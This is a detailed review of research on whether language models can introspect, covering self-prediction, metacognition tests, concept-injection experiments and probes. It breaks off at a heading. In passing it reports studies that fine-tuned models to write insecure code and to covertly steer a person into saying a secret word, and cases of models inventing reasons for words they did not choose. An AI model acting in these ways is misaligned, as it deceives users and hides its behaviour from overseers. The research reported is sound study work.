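GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies and were trained on different data. Llama may therefore learn to predict Llama's behaviour more easily than GPT-4o does, even without introspection. A nearly identical model might have the same advantage. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raised this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* and designed a test that included such models among the outsiders.

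They used 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. Some were versions of the same model that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. The models judged 1,048 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and the other not. Song and colleagues measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure came from the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences:

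direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For the other measure, they asked the model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and compared the probabilities of its two possible replies. They averaged over both orders of the sentences to cancel out any habit of choosing the first one.

They then correlated each model's replies with every model's direct preferences, including its own. Similar models have similar preferences, so a model's replies should correlate quite well with a similar model's preferences even without privileged access. A stronger correlation with its own preferences than this similarity predicted would be evidence of privileged access.

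They found no such advantage. Most models did well on both measures, but the two were only weakly correlated, never above 0.25 even within a single model. A model's replies matched the preferences of similar models better than those of very different ones, but they matched its own preferences no better than those of a nearly identical model. The result was the same when the models had to choose which of two words better continued a text.

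One weakness of this test is that its questions were about English, not about the model. A model that knows the rules can correctly say which sentence is better even if its own probabilities favour the other one. The word-choice experiment partly avoids this problem, because half of its texts were nonsense or random words, which had no correct continuation. But even there, the model was asked which word was better, not which one it would have written.

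The two studies are compatible, because Song and colleagues tested models without special training, and Binder and colleagues' models also did badly before their training. Neither team trained a near twin of Llama on Llama's answers to see whether it predicts them as well as Llama does, which would decide between their interpretations. The test with Claude's answers doesn't decide between them either, because it had no outsider for comparison. Binder and colleagues argue that another model given the same training would be unlikely to change in the same way, but a near twin might.

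### Two definitions of introspection

Researchers also disagree about whether a model must know itself better than an outsider does to count as introspecting. The dispute concerns the experiment in which Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and judged its own temperature setting from it. Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that is causally linked to the report. They deliberately don't require privileged access. If people explain themselves largely by general beliefs about behaviour, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, requiring privileged access might exclude much of human introspection.

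Song and colleagues set a higher standard in their paper with Harvey Lederman. The process must yield information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. It doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. They argue that if another model can judge the temperature just as well by reading the sentence, there is no benefit in asking the model that wrote it.

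One study tested whether four GPT and Gemini models could tell if a sentence had been written at a low temperature (0.5 or less) or a high one (1.5 or more). In some trials, the model that wrote the sentence judged its own temperature. In others, the same model or a different one received only the finished sentence and a description of the task. None of these judgments was more accurate than chance, and the writers did no better than the other judges.

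This is good evidence that these models had no privileged access to their temperature, which is unsurprising, since the network does not receive the setting as input. It also weakens the case under Comșa and Shanahan's own definition, which requires the report to be accurate. But they offered their examples to clarify a concept, and said they were not measuring how often models get the temperature right.

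The condition about computation is important because an outsider with a copy of the network could in principle work out anything the network computes. On a strict reading, though, it would rule out the self-prediction in Binder and colleagues' result as introspection. Anyone who can run Llama can get the second letter of its answer by giving it the bare prompt, which takes no more computation than asking the hypothetical question. Yet Song and colleagues cite the result as evidence of privileged self-access. They presumably have in mind an outsider who cannot run the model. Lindsey's concept-injection experiments come closer to their standard, because nothing in the prompt reveals the altered state to an outsider.

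### Habits that no text described

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to have new habits and then asked the models to describe them. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of these experiments on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). In one, the training examples favoured risky choices, such as an even chance of a large reward over a smaller but certain one. In another, they contained insecure code. The third was a game in which the model had to get a person to say a secret word, such as "ring", without using the word or revealing the aim.

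The examples showed these habits without describing them. Bozoukov and colleagues then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The model trained on gambles identified its habit in 100 per cent of answers, and the one trained on insecure code in 82 per cent. Models trained on the word game identified the secret word in 72 per cent of answers for one word and 68 per cent for another.

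These answers could not have come from pretraining, because the habits did not exist yet, and the fine-tuning examples were not in the context when the models answered. Somehow, the change in their weights let the models describe themselves accurately. But a person who read a few hundred of the examples could easily have named the habit too. Binder and colleagues do not count a fact as introspective knowledge if another model could derive it from the training data. Bozoukov and colleagues class the effect as out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from training examples that are no longer in its context.

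Other explanations involve no self-examination. In their paper on grammar, Song and colleagues suggest that pretraining text may already link insecure code with people's admissions of having written it. Training a model to produce the code could then make the admission more likely too.

Bozoukov and colleagues' results suggest another explanation. They replaced the fine-tuning with a steering vector, a single fixed pattern added to the model's activations, and the models described their habits about as often as before. A constant push towards risk would make a model both choose gambles and say "risk" when asked about its preferences. Similarly, a gloomy mood can lead a person to make gloomy predictions and to describe himself as gloomy, even if he has never reflected on his predictions.

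If this is right, the steering vectors for different habits should have little in common. The vectors for risk-taking and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and adding one rarely led a model to claim the other habit. Models should also find it harder to name a habit that appears only after a certain trigger, because the push is then not constant. According to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), earlier research found that the effect weakens in such cases.

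The self-reports would still be grounded, because a different push would have produced a different report. But they would not be privileged in the sense that Song and Lederman's team require, because an outsider could learn as much with similar effort by offering the model a choice between two bets.

### Habits that nobody trained in deliberately

Developers would usually want to ask a model about habits they didn't intend and may not know about. Blandfort and Pawar compared models' predictions about such habits with those of several outsiders. When the models saw the exact test questions, the correlation between their predictions about themselves and their actual behaviour rose to +0.24. But their predictions about AI agents in general matched their own behaviour about as well, with a correlation of +0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves did better, at +0.35.

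Even with records of its own behaviour in other situations, a model did not predict itself better than an outsider did. The models' predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at +0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, reached +0.28. The best predictor, at +0.53, was the average behaviour of the other models in the same situation.

An outsider can predict a model's behaviour well only if models behave alike. On tests of academic ability, Blandfort and Pawar estimated that about 4 per cent of the reliable variation was specific to a particular model, so self-knowledge could add almost nothing. On tests of whether agents follow a policy, the figure was as high as 97 per cent, yet models showed no stable advantage in predicting themselves there either. The models saw only the beginning of the long interactions in those tests, so they may have failed partly because the interactions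 were hard to forecast.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest why Binder and colleagues' models succeeded where their own failed. When a network reads "Near the summits of Mount", its activations may already represent the likely answer, so training can link the model's self-report to them. But no single computation represents how often a model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations. This is only an interpretation, but it fits the finding that Llama could not predict its own reaction to pressure any better than GPT-4o could.

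Even a full self-description may not capture a model's preferences. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) had ten models write descriptions of themselves, then gave each description to other models as a system prompt. Each model made 110 choices, such as whether a headline should use a memorable rounded figure or an exact but awkward one. A score of 1 meant that two models chose each option at the same rate. A model compared with a fresh copy of itself scored 0.979, and unrelated models scored about 0.89. On average, the self-descriptions did not bring other models' choices any closer to those of the models that wrote them.

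The other models could imitate the author if they had the right information. Their score rose to about 0.96 when Babu and colleagues gave them a list of the author's actual choices. They could also follow a description: when the author had first received a written policy to adopt, the description it then wrote raised the other models' scores by 0.185, almost as much as the policy itself (0.198). But a model's description of its ordinary preferences did not help even the model that wrote it, whose average score fell from 0.979 to 0.918 with the description as its system prompt.

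This doesn't prove that the descriptions were false. Babu and colleagues also tried descriptions, some written by other models, that were based on the author's recorded choices, and these did not help on average either. A few hundred words may be a poor way to convey someone's detailed preferences, even if the writer knows them.

### Answering or delegating

A model that knows what it knows should be able to recognize questions it will get wrong. If asked how confident it is, though, it may repeat what people usually say. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore adapts a method from animal research, in which animals can show uncertainty by declining a trial. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model sees how often a teammate answered earlier questions correctly. For each new question, it chooses whether to answer or let the teammate answer, aiming for the highest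 team score. Ackerman had already tested the model on all the questions, so he could check whether it delegated the ones it tended to get wrong.

A model might do this without any inner sense of confidence, by delegating questions that are long or on an obscure topic, which an outsider could do too. Ackerman therefore statistically removed the effect of such clues and calculated how closely a model's choices still followed its earlier results. Across 17 models and four sets of science and general-knowledge questions, the highest correlation was about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Right and wrong answers are a crude measure of confidence, so he also used how evenly the model had spread its probabilities over the possible answers. On this measure, the best model came close to 0.5.

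Newer models generally did better, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team beat what the stronger of its two players would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Several models were more likely to delegate questions that asked for a number, although they did better than average on those. Some hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025, so the scores may understate what current models can do.

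Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, is closer to Binder and colleagues' experiment. The model sees a question again and is told that its earlier answer was wrong, but not what that answer was. To avoid repeating it, the model has to work out what it would have said. In comparison trials, Ackerman told the model that its answer had been lost and asked it to choose again. Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but even the best showed only about half of the possible increase. For three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini), none of the simpler strategies he considered, such as choosing at random, could explain the results on both sets of questions. These models had not been trained in self-prediction, so models may have some ability to anticipate their own answers without such training.

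What models say about their confidence is weaker evidence that they know their own behaviour better than an outsider does. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) reports that in most models, answers given with higher confidence were more often right. But these models may only have learned which questions are hard for language models in general, which does not require privileged access.

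Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, knew their own abilities. They asked each model whether it could answer a question, then looked at cases in which one model said yes and another said no. If the models knew their own abilities, the one that said yes should usually have done better. On general-knowledge questions, the correlation between saying yes and doing better was only 0.037, and it vanished among models of similar overall accuracy. Reasoning models often solved mathematics problems before reporting whether they could, which made mathematics seem like an exception.

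They also asked selected models about each question 20 times and compared two ways of predicting which answers would be right. One used how often the model answered yes, and the other used the average of all the models' single answers. In the table, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Questions | Model | Its own confidence | All models' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 |
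| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Competition mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The group's opinion therefore predicted a model's performance at least as well as the model's own opinion did, with a negligible difference on academic subjects. A model may still use a confidence signal that it does not express well in words, so this result doesn't refute Ackerman's findings. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) concludes that such signals influence when models abstain. The confidence that models stated predicted correctness less accurately than confidence calculated from their output probabilities, but it still helped to predict when they would abstain.

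A model may also know how much it has learned about a subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) invented thousands of people and wrote between one and eight diary entries for each. They trained models on the entries as separate documents, then asked for all of one person's entries in order, without indicating how many there were. Small models recalled an apparently random number of entries, but larger ones, still with fewer than 3 billion parameters, increasingly recalled the right number if they had enough training examples. Prato and colleagues conclude that these models knew the extent of their own knowledge. But a model could also pass the test by retrieving one entry after another until it found no more, as someone can recite a poem to the end without knowing how many lines it has.

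## Can a model notice and name its own internal states?

Tests of what a model recalls, predicts or delegates don't show which internal state, if any, lies behind the answer. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, avoids this problem by creating the state himself, through concept injection. For example, he injects the concept of bread into a Claude model when the prompt doesn't mention bread. If the model then reports a thought about bread, it probably got it from its activations.

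Lindsey uses "introspection" only for access to states of this kind. He considers predicting one's own answers, as Binder and colleagues' models did, a different ability and calls it self-modelling.

### How to inject a concept

At each layer, and for each word or word fragment, a network's activations form a long list of numbers. To find the part that stands for bread, Lindsey gives the model the request "Tell me about bread" and records the list just before the model answers. He does the same for 100 other words, such as "desks" and "laughter", and subtracts their average:

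bread vector = activations for "bread" − average activations for the other words

The subtraction removes whatever these requests have in common, such as a user wanting to hear about something. Suppose the list had only three numbers, 2, 5 and 1 for bread and 2, 1 and 1 on average. The bread vector would be 0, 4 and 0. Lindsey also made vectors from pairs of prompts. For example, he subtracted the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters. When he injected the result, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting.

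In a new conversation, he adds the vector at one chosen layer:

new activations = old activations + strength × vector

At strength 2, activations of 2, 1 and 1 would become 2, 9 and 1. The addition starts just before the question and continues until the end of the answer.

In the prompt, the user tells the model that they are a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. The user then asks "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the answers. An answer counts as a success only if it is coherent and says yes before naming the right concept.

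The rule about order reflects what Lindsey calls internality, the requirement that the state must not influence the report through text the model has already written. A model under a strong injection soon starts writing about bread, and could then infer from its own words that something was pushing it towards bread.

His last requirement, metacognitive representation, is harder to test. Suppose a researcher injects "love" and asks a model what it is thinking about. The model begins with "I am thinking about", as almost any speaker would, and the injection then pushes it to write "love". The sentence is true, but nothing in the network had registered a thought about love before the word came out. Lindsey wants the model to have represented the fact that it has such a thought, and to report that fact. Asking whether it detects an injected thought is meant to help, because a push towards "love"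 does not by itself produce the word "yes". He accepts that this is only indirect evidence and that he has not found such a representation.

### What Claude noticed

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey used the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the standard Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of layer and strength, so 20 per cent is only about ten successes, and picking the best combination afterwards slightly inflates the result. But the gap between 20 per cent and zero is too large to be due to chance.

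The model failed in several ways. At low strengths it usually noticed nothing. At high strengths the concept dominated its response, and after an injection of "vegetables" it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Sometimes it denied the injection while showing its effect, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When the injection was in late layers, the model sometimes noticed only after it had written the word, and then remarked that this was odd.

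Even a successful answer may be partly made up. When Lindsey injected the concept "constellations", Opus 4.1 reported a sudden awareness of them, "specifically Orion and the Big Dipper", though he had injected nothing about Orion. It also said that it was as if someone had just turned the concept on in its mind. Lindsey warns that the experiment supports only the model's claim to have detected a concept and the name it gave, and that it may have embellished the rest, perhaps because the prompt led it to.

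The result also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of 50 answers gave any sign that the model was aware of the concept.

### Words put in the model's mouth

An injection might work like a hallucination, making the model seem to read a word that isn't there. To check this, Lindsey showed the models a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and injected an unrelated concept while they processed it. In one conversation he asked the model what word came to mind when it read the sentence, and in another he asked it to repeat the sentence word for word. All the models could name the injected concept and repeat the sentence far more often than chance would predict, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The injected concept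 had therefore not simply overwritten the text. Lindsey does not find this very surprising, since earlier research had shown that the middle and later layers hold more abstract information than the words themselves.

Lindsey also ran an experiment that did not ask the model to look inward. He again asked what word came to mind, but he wrote the answer himself, so the transcript showed the model saying "bread" for no reason. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually apologized and called it an accident. He then repeated the test, but added the bread vector while the model was reading the sentence, before the forced answer. This time the model more often claimed that it had meant to say "bread", and it invented a reason why the word had come to mind.

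He ran two controls. In some trials he injected the vector for a random other word, to check that the injection had to match the forced answer. In others he injected the right concept only after the answer, which did not have the same effect. The model therefore seems to compare the word in the transcript with activations from just before it, which contain something like a plan for what to say.

This qualifies the comparison with choice blindness. A model may have no trace of its original answer, but it recomputes what it would probably have said, and it can use that to disown a strange word. Lindsey's injection makes it look as if the model had planned the word. The model's claim that it intended the word is then grounded, because it depends on an internal state, but false.

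The best layer for this experiment was slightly past halfway through the model, not two-thirds of the way. Lindsey takes this as a sign that models have several narrow mechanisms for different kinds of self-report, and no general ability to examine their own states.

### Does injection simply make a model say yes?

Injecting a foreign pattern into a network might disturb it enough to make it more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this with 20 questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the strength used in the main experiment, the injections did not make the model say yes more often. He also considered that injecting the concept of bread might make the model more likely to mention bread, and that it might claim to detect a thought only because this let it do so. When he told the model to talk about any concept it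 liked if it detected nothing, it could mention bread without claiming to detect a thought, but its detection rate was still 18 per cent.

Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so outside researchers have repeated the experiment on open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two of the largest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layer for injection, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 54 per cent of its coherent answers and Llama in 32 per cent. Neither did so without an injection, though there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

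Lederman and Mahowald's controls were more demanding than Lindsey's because the wording stayed closer to the original question. At many layers, the models were as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought as to say that they had, so Lederman and Mahowald focused on the layers where the two rates differed. Even at those layers, under one setting, Qwen said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also said yes in 16 per cent of coherent answers when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were always lower than the rate for the real question at the same layers, so a tendency to say yes explains only part of the effect.

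Other results on open models give less support for introspection. *Introspection or entropy?*, a replication posted online, compares the shift towards "yes" on the introspection question with the shift on unrelated factual questions, and concludes that current open models do not introspect. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model than Lederman and Mahowald's, a general shift towards "yes" can explain all the apparent success.

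One way to avoid this problem is to ask a question that can't be answered with "yes". In a comment on *skepticism about introspection in llms*, a LessWrong post, a researcher describes injecting a concept into one of five sentences and asking the model which one. Larger models were right more often. Llama-3.1-8B, which did no better than its bias on the yes-or-no question, could pick out the right sentence from ten up to 88 per cent of the time, and could tell which of two injections was stronger 83 per cent of the time. It could do this only if the concept was injected in an early layer. These results are good evidence that information about an injection can reach a model's answer without passing through any text, but they do not establish that the model can identify the injected concept.

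### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something is odd but not what it is. At any one layer, Qwen named the right concept in at most 14 per cent of its coherent answers and Llama in at most 13 per cent, far below their best detection rates. "Apple" made up 75 per cent of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21 per cent.

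"Apple" seems to be Qwen's default noun. When simply asked to name a word, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97 per cent. The introspection prompt alone does not have this effect, since the probability of "apple" stayed below 0.02 per cent at every layer without an injection. Apparently, the injection first leads Qwen to say yes, and Qwen then has to name something. Its other wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts Lederman and Mahowald injected.

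They reason that a model with some sense of the content would make related mistakes, such as saying "river" for "ocean". This part of their argument is weaker than it looks, because they told the grading model to be "extremely lenient" and found it too permissive at times. The grading model may therefore have counted many near misses as correct, leaving few related words among the wrong guesses.

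Three further experiments support them without relying on the wrong guesses. In Lindsey's prompt, the model replies "Ok" after the researcher explains the procedure. Lederman and Mahowald replaced this reply with the concept itself, so that the model appeared to say, for example, "Bread" unprompted. Without an injection, the models still never claimed to detect a thought. With an injection, this hint raised the rate of correct naming by up to 18 percentage points and the rate of detection by no more than 11. It helped more with naming than with detection at every layer.

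They also tried stopping the injection before Qwen began to answer. Qwen detected it about as often as before, but named the right concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. This suggests that in the original experiment the continuing injection was pushing the word into the answer. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer. Right guesses appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 when it was at layer 35, possibly because the injection took time to overcome Qwen's tendency to say "apple".

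Lindsey had partly anticipated this. He wrote that the interesting part was how a model notices an injection at all, because any model influenced by a concept tends to talk about it. He had also injected random patterns that stand for no known concept. Opus 4.1 noticed these less easily. They had to be as large as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the usual strength, and even then it reported only 9 out of 100. The concepts it named for them included "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", which Lindsey suspects it made up. If the model only measured the size of a disturbance, it should have noticed random patterns as easily as concepts. It seems to be more sensitive to some kinds of pattern than to others, even if it can't identify what they mean.

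There is also some evidence that an injected concept's content persists after the injection stops. In Lederman and Mahowald's data, stopping the injection early made no significant difference to naming at layers 20 to 40, so some information about the concept must have carried over from the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit and three co-authors (2026) injected concepts only into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model nearly always denied the injection, though its internal computations contained signs of detection. When the prompt included accurate information about how a model might introspect, the detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

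They then used nine concepts and measured how much the model's choice revealed about which one they had injected. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. The model's choices gave 0.61 bits, and 1.05 with the helpful prompt. A model that sensed only a disturbance, and not which concept caused it, would give zero.

The helpful prompt may not have taught the model anything. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a summary of the same work, reports that vague, poetic or technically wrong explanations had a similar effect. These explanations may just have made the model more willing to say yes, although we would then expect more false alarms.

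Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can make a word more likely without the model recognizing why. A person who has just walked past a bakery might choose "bread" from a list of nine words without knowing that the smell had influenced him. Kulveit's experiment does not clearly distinguish this effect from recognition. At most, Lederman and Mahowald's results establish that detection and naming are separable, and that much of the naming in these two models is guesswork. They think the detection is real, and do not conclude that the models fail to introspect. In their view, the models make up the rest, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did.

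### Obsessed with sushi

If a model detects only that something is odd, the oddity might not have to be internal. In Lindsey's experiment, every trial with an unusual state also had an injection, so the results cannot show which of the two the model was reporting. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, therefore added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and put about twenty lines of text before the question. The text told the model, for example, that it was obsessed with sushi and could not stop thinking about it.

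Of the five open models tested, Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection under any condition. The other four often mistook the misleading sushi text for an injection. Gemma-3-27B never reported an injected thought when there was neither an injection nor a misleading text. It reported one in 11 per cent of trials with a real injection and in 49 per cent of trials with only the text.

The model's choice of answers in this test was limited to "a thought was injected" and "nothing was injected". A model that has just read twenty lines about its love of sushi might reasonably say that someone has put a thought into its mind. So Singh and colleagues also offered a third answer, that the researcher had manipulated the prompt. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B with one version of the wording:

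| What the researchers did | Model says "nothing" | Model says "injection" | Model says "prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

When the researchers injected a concept, Llama usually reported some kind of interference, but it was almost as likely to attribute this to the prompt as to an injection. Among trials in which it reported interference, it chose "injection" 52 per cent of the time after a real injection and 38 per cent after the misleading text. This difference may mean little, because the results varied so much from concept to concept. With another wording, the model's answers were close to chance.

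Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. This reading is fair, and Lindsey himself suggested that a mechanism for detecting anomalies might explain his results. But two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about Claude.

Llama missed the manipulated prompt in 55 per cent of trials, although the text was in plain view. A model that cannot reliably answer a question about text in front of it may fail a test of introspection for unrelated reasons. In the main tests, all five models did best with injections at layer 8 or earlier, and Llama-3.1-70B did best at layer 2 of 80. An injection that early alters something close to the model's representation of the words, so it is less surprising that the model confuses it with a change in the words. Opus 4.1 did best much deeper in the network, where the two might be easier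 to tell apart, but nobody outside Anthropic can check this.

Passing this test would not be enough for Singh and colleagues, who want evidence that a network not only uses its activations, as every network does, but also represents them *as* its own. They compare introspection with reflection, a feature of some programming languages that lets a program obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on them, as well as use the values.

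They illustrate the difference with a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passes a threshold. Its reports could be very reliable and would meet Lindsey's first three criteria, but the rule only detects size and doesn't represent a mental state. To check whether a model is doing more than this, one could test it when the activations are large without an injection, or when an injection leaves their size unchanged. Evidence that the model uses the signal for something else, such as hedging an answer, would also help.

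Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is stricter than Lindsey's, since he defines introspective awareness by what it does. For a user who only wants to know whether a report is true, a reliable alarm would be useful even if it failed the stricter standard. But an alarm that responds to both odd prompts and altered activations doesn't reliably indicate either.

### Guessing labels made from activations

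In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues recorded a model's activations on sentences about morally good and bad acts and fitted a simple classifier to those activations. The classifier labeled each new sentence 0 or 1, depending on which side of a line its activations fell. The researchers then showed the model a series of sentences with these labels and asked it to label others. It did clearly better than chance, which they interpreted as a sign that it could monitor its own activations.

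The labels come from the activations, but a reader can also work them out from the sentences. One parent tells a crying baby that she loves her, and another tells a crying baby that she hates her. After a few such examples, any reader would guess that the labels concern morality.

Singh and colleagues removed this clue by shuffling the moral labels before fitting the classifier. The classifier still drew a definite line through the activations, with each sentence on one side or the other, but the sides no longer meant anything. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results.

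Ji-An's team had also made labels without using morality, from the directions in which the activations varied most. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers to predict these labels from the input alone, meaning the numbers that stand for each word before any layer has processed them. With the same number of examples, the classifiers matched or beat the models, so an outsider with no access to the activations could do just as well.

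Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a 2026 study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. The study's labels measured how strongly a model's activations favoured each of two conflicting beliefs, such as that the capital of France is Paris or Rome. Gemma-3-27B had predicted the labels for the true belief with 48 per cent accuracy, but a classifier given only two names from each example, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 57 per cent. For Llama 3-70B, the figures were 46 per cent for the model and 50 per cent for the classifier. Singh's team suspects that the classifier was using something as simple as how common the names are.

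None of this proves that models lack access to such states, since learning an arbitrary direction in a space with thousands of dimensions from a few hundred examples may be too hard. But the original results no longer count as evidence for privileged access, because people without that access could have produced the same results.

### Trying to raise a hidden score

Models might be able to control their activations even if they cannot describe them. Lindsey told Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about aquariums, and found that their activations moved towards the aquarium vector. When he told them *not* to think about aquariums, the activations moved towards it less, but still more than towards the vectors for unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction. But the prompt named the concept each time, so the model could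 represent the concept without knowing anything about its own states. Lindsey acknowledges that this ability may not involve introspection.

*In-Context Neurofeedback*, a study from September 2026, does not tell models which internal state is being measured. It borrows a method in which people try to enlarge a circle on a screen. The circle's size depends on their brain activity, but nobody tells them how, so they learn by trial and error. In the study, four open models had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn they received a score from 0 to 100, and their only task was to raise it. A classifier calculated the score from their activations, for instance by judging how positive the sentence's sentiment was. Someone reading the conversation could not tell what the score measured.

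Each sentence went through three versions of the game. One rewarded positive sentiment, another rewarded negative sentiment, and the third gave random scores. In tests on the middle layer, the measured sentiment became more positive in all three versions, even when this lost the models points. Most of the change was therefore drift unrelated to the score.

The statistical test compared the two opposite rewards at the end of the game across three kinds of sentence, four models, five layers and two measures. The difference was significant and in the right direction in 45 of the 120 comparisons, far more than chance should produce. But the differences were all less than about half of the normal variation between sentences. Qwen3-8B accounted for 19 of the 45 significant results and the larger Qwen3-32B for only 6, so the ability did not grow with size. At best, these models have a slight and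 unreliable influence over states that the text does not identify for them.

### A year of repeating the experiment

Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (2026) reviews the year of research on concept injection that followed Lindsey's first results. Shiller repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results he could explain without assuming introspection. He calls the overall picture "fairly messy". He thinks other factors can explain much of what looks like access to internal states and generally undermine the case for introspection, but that no definite conclusion is possible yet.

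A model's answers about its internal states depend partly on how it has learned to talk about itself. Developers often train models to deny that they have thoughts or feelings, and a model may say that it detects nothing for that reason alone. In Lindsey's comparison of different versions of Claude, some older models were reluctant to take part, and versions with less training in refusing requests sometimes did better at detecting injected thoughts. But several of those versions also claimed to detect thoughts when none had been injected. Models that had only been pretrained gave so many false positives that they did no better than chance. An experiment that counts only "yes" and "no" answers will therefore mix up the character a model has learned to play with whatever access the network has to its internal states.

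Shiller's conclusion also depends on where he places the burden of proof. He thinks we shouldn't expect today's training methods to produce introspection, so he prefers a simpler explanation if it fits the data about as well. Someone who thought introspection would help a model predict text, or notice when a user had attributed words to it that it didn't write, might see the same results as stronger evidence of introspection.

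Outsiders cannot test the models with the best claim to introspection. Similar results appear in open models for less interesting reasons, so Shiller argues that researchers with special access must now show that their results are different. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026), which Lindsey also worked on, is one attempt to go further. It reports that models keep a small set of internal representations available for report and reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of processing that they cannot put into words. These representations arise in the model's ordinary work, so studying them avoids one of the main weaknesses of concept injection, which is that models never encounter injected thoughts in training or normal use.

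## What happens inside a model when it reports on itself?

When a language model answers a question about its own state, it runs a new computation, and that computation doesn't have to use the state it is describing. Training rewards the model for writing likely or well-rated words, regardless of how the network produced them. The model can therefore contain information about itself that never appears in its answer.

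### Information that the answer leaves out

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) measured how large this gap can be in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They gave OLMo 3 32B, an open model, nine numbered sentences. While it read one of them, they disturbed its activations by adding a pattern four times as large as its typical activations. They then asked the model, "Which sentence was altered?" For comparison, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model answered.

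OLMo's developer has published copies of the model from different stages of pretraining, which made it possible to follow the gap over time. The information was present long before the model could use it to answer. In an early copy, the probe found the right sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model was right 11.1 per cent of the time, which is what guessing would give. In the finished pretrained model, the probe was right 99.1 per cent of the time and the model 89.6 per cent.

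Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time. A disturbance leaves a trace simply because the network passes activations from earlier words to later ones. Rubin and colleagues therefore warn that a model can locate a disturbance without having broad access to its own computation. Their comparison favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model had seen none. The gap also depends on where the disturbance enters. Moving it from the first layer to one six layers later cut the finished model's accuracy from 89.6 to 37.7 per cent.

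Turning a trace into an answer takes many layers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) describes a similar test with five sentences, in which the researchers injected a concept at layer 2 and read the model's emerging answer at each later layer. That answer was right 28 per cent of the time at layer 4, 60 per cent at layer 12 and 72 per cent at layer 20, after which accuracy stopped improving. This would explain why the model could not locate concepts injected at layer 20.

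### A default answer of "no"

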